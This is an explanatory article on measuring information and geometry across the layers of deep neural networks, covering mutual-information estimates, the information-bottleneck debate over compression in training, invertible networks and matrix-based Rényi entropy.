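# Information and geometry measures across the layers of deep networks, and what they show about abstraction and concepts

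## Layers, information and abstraction

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those the previous layer produced. To study this process, researchers measure one quantity at every layer and plot it from input to output. The quantity may be the mutual information between the layer and the input, the accuracy of a probe (a small model trained to predict the label from the layer's activations), or the intrinsic dimension of the data in that layer, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe them. The plotted curve is a depth trend. Many researchers read depth trends as a record of abstraction, in which the network keeps what matters across many images and drops the rest. Some also conclude that later layers hold higher-level concepts, meaning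 properties that people can name, such as "striped" or "wheel".

### Inside a convolutional classifier

Most of this research concerns convolutional image classifiers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies one that closely follows AlexNet, the eight-layer network that in 2012 almost halved the error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper's network takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. The first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a block of 147 weights that covers 7 by 7 pixels in all three channels. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation. The sums form a new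 grid, called a feature map, with high values where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A function called ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Each filter produces one feature map, and the 96 maps become the input channels of the second layer.

The network applies each filter at every position in the image because a pattern that appears in one place could appear anywhere, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explained in a review of deep learning for *Nature*. Max pooling then shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so a pattern that shifts by a pixel often gives the same output. After five convolutional layers, the 150,528 numbers of the input have been reduced to 9,216, arranged as 256 maps of 6 by 6. Fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, and the output layer gives each class a probability.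 The network learns its filters during training, which adjusts all the weights in small steps that raise the probability of the correct class.

Newer networks are deeper and add residual connections, also known as skip connections, in which a block of layers computes a correction that is added to the block's input. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes the block in ResNet50, a common example, as a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution, and another 1×1 convolution that expands the channels again. A 1×1 filter combines only the channels at a single position. A 3×3 filter over 128 channels takes 1,152 numbers as input at a time.

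The fifth layer computes 9,216 numbers for each photograph, one per unit. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 9,216-dimensional space, and that point is the layer's representation of the photograph. Ten thousand photographs form a cloud of ten thousand points, which the next layer maps into its own space. Geometric measures describe the shape of the cloud at each layer, for instance which photographs lie next to each other.

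### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, it is $H(X) = -\sum p(x)\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Suppose a toy dataset has four equally likely photographs: a cat in bright light, the same cat in dim light, a dog in bright light, and the same dog in dim light. Identifying the photograph takes two yes-or-no questions, so the entropy is 2 bits. The label $Y$, cat or dog, has an entropy of 1 bit.

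Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. For the input $X$ and the activations $T$ of a layer, it is $I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T)$, where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input and $H(X \mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $T$ is known. If the input is equally likely to be any of four photographs, showing a cat or a dog under one of two kinds of lighting, then $H(X)$ is 2 bits. If the layer gives both cat photographs the same activations and both dog photographs a different set, the animal can be determined from the activations but the lighting can't. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

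| What the layer distinguishes | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Bits about the lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four photographs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat from dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bright from dim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The bright cat from the other three | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

A layer that separates cats from dogs and a layer that separates bright images from dim ones can have the same mutual information with the input, even though the first is ideal for a cat-dog classifier and the second is useless to it. A fall in this mutual information therefore shows how much information about the input was lost, but not what that information was about.

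The data processing inequality limits how these numbers can change with depth. If layer 1 computes its activations from the input alone, and layer 2 from layer 1 alone, then $I(X;T_1) \ge I(X;T_2)$. Likewise, for the label, $I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;T_1) \ge I(Y;T_2)$. Once a layer has merged the two cat photographs, no later layer can distinguish them. Even the best classifier's last layer therefore holds no more information about the label than the raw pixels do, so any gain from depth must be of some other kind. Residual connections complicate the chain because activations can bypass a layer. Achille and Soatto (2017) pointed out in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that single layers in such a network need not form a chain but whole blocks still do, so the inequality applies from block to block.

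### From edges to objects

Depth trends are supposed to quantify an idea that is older than most of them: early layers respond to edges, middle layers to textures and parts, and late layers to objects. Much of the evidence later authors cite for this idea comes from Zeiler and Fergus. They wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had caused a given activation, so they built a "deconvnet", which runs the classifier's operations in reverse. They passed a photograph through the classifier, picked one activation in one layer and set all others in that layer to zero. Then they worked back to the pixels. At each pooling step they put the value back where the maximum had been, and at each convolution they applied the transposed versions of the same filters. They did this for the nine strongest activations in each of a random subset of feature maps.

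The resulting images for layer 2 showed corners and combinations of edges and colours. Those for layer 3 showed textures, such as mesh, and printed text. Layer 4 was more specific to classes, with dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 showed whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over test photographs. The activity of the feature map dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the visualisation.

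Two years later, the review by LeCun and colleagues gave this picture its standard wording: edges, then motifs (particular arrangements of edges), then parts of familiar objects, then objects. The review attributed this hierarchy to the world as much as to the network, since images are themselves built up in this way. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning Invariant Representations*, gives the example of a dog, which consists of a head and limbs. The head consists of eyes, nose and mouth, and these consist of textures and edges. The 2015 review was cautious in places, saying for instance that the third layer "may" assemble motifs into parts. Later writers have been less cautious. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026), a paper on decoding brain recordings, presents the progression from low-level primitives to "abstract concepts in deep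 layers" as background, without qualification.

Zeiler and Fergus described a weakness in their original visualisations. The recorded positions of the maxima come from one photograph, so the reconstruction resembles a piece of that photograph. A dog in a layer-5 reconstruction, for example, comes partly from the dog in the photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that the method gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max pooling. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objected that interpretations of such visualisations are subjective and usually rest on visual inspection by the people who devised the method.

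*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) later supported the rough order from colours and textures to parts and objects by counting the units that detected each kind of concept. The study compared the regions where each unit was most active with pixel-by-pixel labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Colour and texture detectors dominated the first two convolutional layers of AlexNet, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. However, among units that people could interpret, human raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in the fifth layer and only 37% in the first, where the list of concepts had few suitable entries.

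In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) sorted images into categories by edge density, colour warmth and texture, then measured how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours shared its category. In the early layers of all four models, the share was above 48%, against about 15% for a random arrangement. It fell in the late layers of the two models trained to classify, but stayed high in DINOv2, which learns without labels, and in iGPT, which learns to predict the next pixel. Grouping images by low-level features in early layers therefore looks general, while the later loss of low-level detail seems to depend on what the network is trained to do.

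### Four meanings of abstraction

Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, noted that the word "abstraction" comes from the Latin for "to drag away from". Researchers have measured at least four different things under that name.

One is insensitivity to nuisances. Achille and Soatto defined a nuisance $N$ as a variable that affects the image but carries no information about the label, like the lighting in the toy dataset. They proved that if a layer $T$ keeps all the label information in the input, then $I(T;N) \le I(X;T) - I(X;Y)$. For the layer that tells all four photographs apart, the bound is 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the lighting. For the layer that only tells cat from dog, it is zero. Under that condition, losing information about the input removes information about nuisances, and the last layer is the least sensitive. The bound can fail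 if a layer loses label information, as in the layer that separates bright from dim, which keeps the nuisance and loses the label. Zeiler and Fergus measured insensitivity directly by shifting, scaling and rotating five photographs. Small changes to the photographs altered the representation much more in the first layer than in the seventh, although rotation still tended to change the output.

Abstraction can also mean that the label is easy to read out. Two photographs of Samoyeds, a white dog breed, may differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds look nearly identical. A linear classifier, which separates pixel space with one flat boundary, could not group the two Samoyeds while excluding the wolf. LeCun and colleagues described the hidden layers as distorting the space until such a boundary works. Ease of readout can increase with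 depth, although the data processing inequality means that the information itself cannot, and it is the most natural candidate for what depth adds.

A stricter criterion is that images group according to a semantic hierarchy. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues, 2020) looked for regions where the points of a layer crowd together, and found that broad groups of related categories form before narrow ones, while clusters for single categories appear only close to the output. Labels can be easy to read out without such a hierarchy. If a network placed 1,000 classes in 1,000 clusters, all equally far apart, a linear classifier could identify every class perfectly even though a beagle would be no closer to a poodle than to a teapot.

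The remaining meaning of abstraction comes from neuroscience and concerns transfer to new conditions. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys and called a variable abstract if a linear decoder trained under some conditions could still read it under conditions absent from its training. They showed why ordinary decoding is too weak a test. If each condition corresponds to a random point in the activity space of enough neurons, a linear decoder can separate any grouping of the points, but it fails on new conditions because the positions of points that share a value of the variable are unrelated.

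*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a formula for how well a shape classifier transfers from one colour to another. The direction of "square" among red things, $u_{red}$, is the average representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and $u_{blue}$ is the same difference for blue things. The abstraction score $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between these two directions, so it is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. A shape classifier trained on red examples and tested on blue ones has an error rate of about $\Phi(-\alpha\lVert u_{blue}\rVert / 2\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue points along the classifier's direction and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages for blue squares and blue circles are $4\sigma$ apart, the error is about 2% at $\alpha = 1$, 16% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and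 50% (chance) at $\alpha = 0$.

The four don't always occur together in real networks. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports on probes trained to distinguish the object in an image from its background. Probes on early layers did better than chance on natural images but fell to about chance in new test conditions, so the distinction could be read out but the readout did not transfer. Mahaut and Baroni found that the late layers of DINOv2 grouped an image of a dog on grass with images of other dogs, often of the same breed, that also had grassy backgrounds.

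### From a curve to concepts

The inference that depth trends invite has three steps:

1. A measure changes with depth.
2. So the network is abstracting.
3. So its layers hold concepts of rising level.

Papers often link differences between layers to abstraction in a single sentence. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) describes 128 feature maps from the eight convolutional layers of a classifier for eye scans. The early maps show edges and the last ones show sparse, localised activity, which the paper calls "consistent with progressively more abstract feature representations". Doimo more cautiously wrote of a "possible connection" between the intrinsic dimension of a representation and its semantic expressiveness.

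A change in a measure across layers is evidence of abstraction only if simpler causes can be ruled out. The data processing inequality guarantees that the true mutual information with the input never rises along a chain of layers, even in an untrained network with random weights. Architecture also forces information loss, since ReLU discards negative values and a layer with fewer outputs than inputs may be unable to preserve everything it receives. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore compared trained layers with random ones of the same shape, and found that the effect of training on how much of a layer's input can be recovered from its output differs between architectures. Even a trend that comes from training is evidence of abstraction only in the sense that the measure tracks.

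Measures taken across layers are harder to interpret as evidence about concepts than about abstraction. Mahaut and Baroni gave the example of a network that sorts images by shape and colour. It could separate the shapes in one layer and the colours in the next, or the other way round, and arrive at the same final representation. Suppose there are two shapes and two colours, equally common. A probe for the four combined classes would then score 50% after the first of these layers and 100% after the second, whichever concept the network separated first. A feature in a late layer is not necessarily a high-level concept either. One of the layer-5 feature maps visualised by Zeiler and Fergus responded to the grass behind the objects.

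Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the space of the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation preserves every distance between points and everything a linear classifier can read, so mutual information, intrinsic dimension, nearest neighbours and the accuracy of an unrestricted linear probe do not change. But the number of distinct concepts that matched individual units fell by 80%. The concepts are arguably still there after the rotation, as directions that no longer line up with units. Finding those directions requires examples labelled with the concept, which a depth trend computed from the inputs and class labels does not provide.

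## Mutual information between a layer and its input or label

The best-known theory that judges a layer by its bits is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999. It takes a signal $X$ and a variable of interest $Y$, and looks for the summary $T$ of the signal that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(Y;T).$$

The score adds 1 for every bit the summary keeps about the signal and subtracts $\beta$ for every bit it keeps about $Y$, so lower is better. For the four photographs of a cat and a dog in bright and dim light, with $\beta = 2$, a layer that tells all four apart scores 2 − 2 = 0, and so does a layer that gives every photograph the same activations. A layer that separates only bright from dim scores 1. A layer that separates only cat from dog scores 1 − 2 = −1, the lowest possible value. With $\beta$ below 1, a layer that keeps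 no information would have the lowest score.

In this theory, the ideal layer keeps all the information the input contains about the label and nothing else. The theory thus frames abstraction, in the sense of insensitivity to input variation that is irrelevant to the label, as an optimisation problem.

### Two phases in a small network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, took up the idea that a deep network optimises this trade-off in each successive layer. They plotted each layer as a point in the information plane, with its information about the input on the horizontal axis and its information about the label on the vertical axis, and tracked how the points moved during training.

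Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a tiny network whose input was a string of 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 possible inputs, split evenly between two classes. The hidden layers had 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, each with the activation function tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To calculate information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin number, so the state of a three-unit layer might be (4, 30, 17). They then counted how many of the 4,096 inputs led to each state. Because the input $X$ determines the state $T$, $H(T \mid X)$ is zero, and the layer's information about the input equals the entropy of the distribution given by these counts.

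Early in training, the layers' information about the label rose fast. In a much longer second phase, their information about the input slowly fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these phases fitting and compression. They argued that compression helps a network generalise, or do well on new data. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples.

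These claims are about changes during training, whereas a depth trend compares layers at one point in training. But both rely on the same estimate of mutual information, which also fell from layer to layer in this network. If the estimate had been sound, researchers could have used that decline as a direct measure of abstraction.

### The challenge from ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, an update of a 2018 conference paper). When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Using a kernel estimator, which works from the distances between points instead of bins, they found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

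A model with a single hidden unit explains why binned estimates of the mutual information between a layer and its input change differently during training with tanh and ReLU. The unit multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight $w$ and applies tanh. When $w$ is small, all activations lie near zero. As $w$ grows, they spread over more bins and the estimate rises. Once $w$ is very large, tanh returns almost exactly −1 or 1 for nearly every input, so the activations occupy two bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero whatever the weight, and the other half spread over more bins as $w$ grows. Weights tend to grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls with tanh but only rises with ReLU.

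Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the dispute in *Information Bottleneck*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered Saxe and colleagues' conference submission in the public review forum, under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They accused the group of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression.

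Their experiments did not support the other two claims either. Tanh networks compressed about as much when each update used the whole dataset, which removes the randomness from the updates. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed while it overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Linear networks never compressed, and they generalised well or badly depending on how many training examples they had.

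Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 input numbers, of which 30 determined the target and 70 were noise. The hidden layer's information about the 70 noise inputs grew at first, then fell as its information about the 30 relevant ones increased. Its total information about the input never fell. A network can therefore discard irrelevant information while the total goes up, and anyone who tracks only the total would miss this.

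### Why the true value does not move

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) covers 20 sets of experiments. Six found compression, five found none (one of them by Shwartz-Ziv, with Alexander Alemi), and nine had mixed results. Geiger's explanation of the disagreement starts from a problem that Saxe and colleagues had also stressed: in an ordinary network, the true mutual information between a layer and the input is either infinite or a constant.

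The mutual information between a layer and its input can be infinite. For example, if the input can be any real number between 0 and 1 and a unit computes its tanh, different inputs always give different outputs. Each extra decimal place of the activation reveals about one more decimal place of the input, which is worth about 3.3 bits, and there is no limit to the number of places. Rana Ali Amjad and Geiger proved that the mutual information is infinite for deterministic networks with continuous inputs and many common activation functions, including tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of removing them. This also holds when deeper layers have fewer units, because a deterministic network can still encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, as *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den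 Berg and colleagues, 2019) points out.

The usual way to avoid an infinite value is to treat the dataset as if it contained every possible input. The mutual information between a layer and the input is then $\log_2 N$ for a dataset of $N$ different inputs, provided that no two of them produce exactly the same activations. For the 4,096 binary strings, this is 12 bits. Two inputs rarely produce the same activations, because a dataset is tiny compared with the space its inputs come from and most activation functions are strictly increasing over at least part of their range. For almost any choice of weights, including random ones, most networks therefore produce different activations for every input, which also preserves all the information about the label. In these networks, the correct value of the mutual information with the input is $\log_2 N$ at every layer, both before and after training.

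Unlike the layer in the cat-and-dog example, a real layer hardly ever gives two photographs identical activations. It may bring them very close together, but mutual information doesn't depend on distance, so two points a billionth apart count as fully distinct.

### What binning measures

Since the true value is constant, any movement in the information plane must come from the estimator. Geiger illustrates this with a made-up layer of two units and a dataset of 512 images in four equal-sized classes. The images of each class form a cluster, and only the bin size varies.

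| Size of the bins | Occupied bins | Estimated bits about the input | Estimated bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| So small that every image has its own bin | 512 | 9 | 2 |
| Large enough to hold one class cluster each | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| So large that one bin holds everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With 512 equally full bins the entropy is $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits, and with four it is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The network is the same in all three rows, and the true value is 9 bits in each, even though the middle row looks like a perfect information bottleneck that keeps all the information about the label and discards the rest.

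Shrinking all the activations while the bins stay fixed has the same effect as enlarging the bins. A falling estimate can therefore mean that the activations have gathered into clusters or that they have all shrunk. Both are geometric compression, and neither requires any loss of information. The clusters also don't have to match the classes. If the layer grouped the 512 images into four equal clusters by lighting, and lighting were unrelated to class, the estimated mutual information would still be 2 bits with the input but 0 with the label.

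Goldfeld and colleagues tested this interpretation on the original 12-input network. As they made the bins smaller, the estimates approached 12 bits at every stage of training, and the compression disappeared. With coarser bins, the estimate varied with how tightly the points clustered. They concluded that the earlier experiments, including those of Saxe and colleagues, had tracked clustering. Geiger adds that information planes made with different estimators cannot contradict each other, because they plot different quantities on axes with the same names.

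Binned estimates can also violate the data processing inequality, under which a later layer cannot hold more information than an earlier one. Suppose two images give a unit in the first layer the activations 0.01 and 0.02, and the bins are 0.1 wide. Both activations fall in the same bin, so the estimate is 0 bits. The second layer multiplies its input by 100 and obtains 1 and 2, which fall in different bins, so the estimate is 1 bit. The estimate rises even though the second layer has gained no information, because that layer used the exact activations while the first layer's estimate used only their bin numbers. The inequality applies only when each step receives nothing but the previous step's output. Lorenzen and colleagues found a real case in a ReLU network binned with 30 bins, where the estimated information about the label rose again at a later layer.

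The estimate also depends on the layer's width. With $m$ bins per unit, a layer of $d$ units has at most $m^d$ states, so the estimate cannot exceed $d \log_2 m$ bits. Geiger describes a network in which a layer of two units fed into a layer of twelve. The estimated information about the input was higher in the wider layer throughout training, even though that layer received all its input from the narrow one. The same effect could explain why Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's estimates fell with depth, since their layers narrowed from ten units to three. The upper limit does not constrain their estimates, because three units with 30 bins each allow 27,000 states, more than the 4,096 inputs. But inputs are far more likely to share a state among 27,000 than among the 590 trillion states of a ten-unit layer. When layers narrow with depth, a fall in the estimate may therefore mostly reflect their widths.

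### Adding noise to the network

Mutual information between a layer and the input becomes finite and can vary if the network itself loses some information about the input. Goldfeld and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, both during training and afterwards. When two activations are closer together than the scale of the noise, they become hard to distinguish from the next layer's input. The data processing inequality also holds in these networks. A little noise barely affected performance. Their convolutional network for MNIST made 50 errors on average without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

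In a noisy version of the 12-input tanh network, compression occurred because of clustering. The fifth layer has three units, so it maps each input to a point in a cube. Information about the input rose while the points spread out, then began to fall around the 80th pass through the data as they gathered in clusters. It fell further when the tanh units later pushed the points into opposite corners of the cube. Goldfeld and colleagues then constrained the weights so that few units reached the flat ends of tanh. The tight clusters and the compression disappeared, and accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

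Choosing a noise level raises the same problem as choosing a bin size. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single tanh unit to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. With weak noise, the unit's information about the input fell in two steps as the first three points merged. With stronger noise, those three were indistinguishable from the start, and the information only rose as the two classes moved apart. The values are correct in both cases, but whether they show compression depends on the noise level the experimenter chose. The number of samples needed to estimate them also grows exponentially with the number of units.

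Few practical networks add noise in this way, but many use dropout, which multiplies activations by random numbers during training. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) showed in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random number centred on 1, makes the information finite under mild conditions. The common version, which switches off random units, leaves it infinite. There is always some chance that no units are switched off, in which case the activations are exact and the information is infinite, so the average over all cases is infinite too.

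Adilova and colleagues' estimates for networks with Gaussian dropout showed clear compression on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Binning estimates for the same networks showed none. This is hard to reconcile with the account that compression is simply clustering, because binning should detect clustering. They suggested that the compression may not be geometric, or that they may have had too few samples for binning to work, but could not decide between the two. They also found that the layers often held orders of magnitude more information about the input than about the label, which makes it doubtful that compression explains generalisation.

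### Quantised and binary networks

Rounding also makes information finite. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only 256 values, which is 8 bits per unit. Binning rounds activations only for the measurement, but these networks passed the rounded values to the next layer, so no estimator was necessary. On the 4,096 binary strings, averaged over 50 runs, the output layer compressed in every setting. The only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network, and no hidden layer in the ReLU network did. The two phases reported in 2017 were therefore not just an artefact of binning, but Saxe and colleagues were right that they depend on the activation function.

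On MNIST, this method detected changes in mutual information only in a network with a two-unit layer, which reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, and their mutual information stayed at the maximum throughout training in every layer except the last.

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) studied networks with one bit per unit and asked how many samples a reliable measurement requires. A layer of $D$ binary units has $k = 2^D$ possible patterns. The obvious way to estimate its entropy is to count how often each pattern occurs in $N$ samples. But when there are far more patterns than samples, nearly every sample shows a different pattern, and the estimate settles at $\log_2 N$ regardless of the true entropy. In a simulation with 1,000 samples, the estimate began to fall short at seven or eight units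 and levelled off near 10 bits, while the true entropy kept growing with each added unit.

The required number of samples grows roughly as $(k/\log_2 k)^2$, where $k$ is the number of possible states of the layer. Ten binary units have 1,024 states and need $(1024/10)^2$, or about 10,500, samples, so the 10,000 test images of MNIST are enough for a layer of at most about ten units. An earlier study of binary networks had used layers of 20 units. Nothnagel and Geiger applied the same reasoning to criticise the 8-bit networks of Lorenzen and colleagues, in which a layer of eight units has about $10^{19}$ possible states and would need about $10^{35}$ samples. The criticism is serious for MNIST, whose images are a small sample of all the digits people might write. It is weaker for the binary strings, because Lorenzen and colleagues used all 4,096 possible inputs.

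Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 binary networks on the binary strings, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. They measured nearly all of them in layers narrow enough for the estimate to be reliable. In most experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. However, in the examples they plotted, the peak came in the first epoch, when random weights produce random patterns, so these networks did not repeat the rise and fall reported in 2017. One MNIST network ended with slightly more than 3.3 bits ($\log_2 10$) of information about the input. Its last hidden layer had apparently collapsed to about ten patterns, one for each digit, which is close to what the information bottleneck describes.

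Nothnagel and Geiger tested whether networks that end training with less information about the input are more accurate, as they should be if compression helps networks to generalise. They varied the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and calculated the rank correlation between final information and accuracy for 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. The correlation was significantly negative, as predicted, in only four. In twelve it was significantly positive, so networks with more information were more accurate, although two of these twelve involved layers too wide for a reliable estimate. The remaining three showed no clear relation. On MNIST alone, the coefficient was −0.76 for one architecture and 0.78 for another. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information usefully, by dropping what is irrelevant, or harmfully, by dropping what the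 task needs. Too strong a penalty on the weights may cause harmful loss.

### Convolutional layers and invertible networks

Most of these networks were small and fully connected. In the convolutional classifiers covered by Geiger's review, estimates for the convolutional layers stayed close to $\log_2 N$ throughout training, as they would if the layers were invertible on the dataset. Goldfeld and colleagues found this in a convolutional MNIST network even with only two bins per unit, one for negative activations and one for positive. Nearly every one of 10,000 digits still had its own pattern, and the estimate was about 13.3 bits in all four layers throughout training, although the network used max pooling. This is less surprising given that the third layer has 128 units, so two bins per unit allow $2^{128}$ patterns.

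The geometry of the same layers did change, though the mutual information did not reflect it. In the third and fourth layers, which are fully connected, digits of the same class were closer together than digits of different classes, even after a single pass through the training data. The two convolutional layers did little to separate the classes.

Being invertible on a dataset is a weak property. It requires only that someone with a list of the 10,000 images could work out which one produced a given set of activations. The activations may still lack the detail needed to redraw an image that is not on the list, and max pooling certainly discards some detail. Ordinary classifiers may therefore depend on a loss of information that the dataset is too small to reveal.

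Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, showed that good classification does not require such a loss. They built a deep convolutional network that can be run backwards exactly, from the last representation before the classification step to the original pixels. Each block splits its input into two halves, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, and computes

$$x' = \tilde{x}, \qquad \tilde{x}' = x + F(\tilde{x}),$$

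where $F$ is a stack of convolutions and ReLUs. To undo the block, one reads off $\tilde{x} = x'$, computes $F(\tilde{x})$ again and subtracts it from $\tilde{x}'$ to recover $x$. $F$ itself need not be invertible, since the reverse pass only ever runs it forwards. In place of pooling, the network rearranges its numbers: a square of four neighbouring values in one channel becomes a single position in four channels. The only steps that lose information come at the very end, where the network averages over positions, applies a last ReLU and projects the result onto the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

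One version had an error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as a standard 50-layer ResNet, but used 181 million weights compared with the ResNet's 26 million. A second version, with 29 million weights and as many activations in each layer as numbers in the image, had an error rate of 26.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues thought further engineering could narrow this gap.

Ordinary classifiers may still lose a good deal of information, and other researchers have found it hard to reconstruct images from their later layers. But the i-RevNet performs about as well without losing any information before its final step, so until then its mutual information with the input cannot fall, either in training or with depth. Jacobsen and colleagues proposed that its layers work by gradual contraction and linear separation, meaning that with depth, variation within a class shrinks and the classes become easier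 to divide with flat boundaries, while every image remains recoverable. Recovery is sensitive to small errors, because in many directions a tiny change to the representation corresponds to a large change in the image. The network keeps those details as differences so small that binning with any reasonable bin size would erase them.

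## Kernel and decoder estimates of information in convolutional layers

Binning estimates information poorly in large convolutional layers. In Goldfeld and colleagues' MNIST network, the estimates stayed at the maximum in every layer. In *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization*, Jónsson, Cherubini and Eleftheriou (2020) got estimates that were too low. They trained VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers and up to 512 feature maps in a layer, on CIFAR-10 and binned its activations. In the last few convolutional layers, the estimated information about the label was close to zero, which would imply near-chance accuracy, but the network's accuracy was above 90%.

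Researchers have therefore tried two other approaches. One is to calculate an entropy from the similarities between a layer's activations for different images. The other is to train a second network to reconstruct each image from its activations in that layer.

### Entropy from a similarity matrix

Luis Sanchez Giraldo, Murali Rao and José Príncipe devised the similarity method, known as matrix-based Rényi entropy. It starts from the activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of one layer for $N$ images. A Gaussian kernel converts the distance between two images into a similarity:

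$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The similarity is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 when the distance is much larger than the kernel width $\sigma$. Dividing every entry by $N$ gives a matrix $A$ whose diagonal adds up to 1. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the factors by which it stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged, are never negative and also add up to 1. The method treats them as probabilities and calculates

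$$S_\alpha(A) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i^\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the familiar $-\sum \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i$. Studies of neural networks usually set $\alpha$ to 1.01 or use the limit itself. With four images, the method gives these results:

| Position of the four images | Eigenvalues | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same place | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
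| Two tight pairs, far apart | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1 |
| All far apart | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 2 |

The entropy reflects the number of groups, since $k$ equal, well-separated groups give $\log_2 k$ bits. But the kernel width $\sigma$ determines what counts as a group. Suppose the four images lie at the corners of a 1 by 100 rectangle. The entropy is 2 bits for $\sigma = 0.1$, 1.72 for $\sigma = 1$, 1.03 for $\sigma = 10$ and 0.03 for $\sigma = 1000$. Shrinking all the activations a hundredfold while $\sigma$ stays at 10 also reduces the entropy from 1.03 to 0.03.

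For the joint entropy of two variables, the method multiplies their similarity matrices entry by entry and rescales the result so that its diagonal again adds up to 1. Two images then count as similar only if they are similar in both matrices. The mutual information is

$$I(A;B) = S(A) + S(B) - S(A,B).$$

For example, four photographs might show a cat and a dog, each in bright and dim light. A narrow kernel on the pixels treats all four as distinct, so the input has an entropy of 2 bits. A layer that separates only cats from dogs has an entropy of 1 bit. No two photographs are similar in both kernel matrices, so the joint entropy is 2 bits and the estimated mutual information is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, which is correct.

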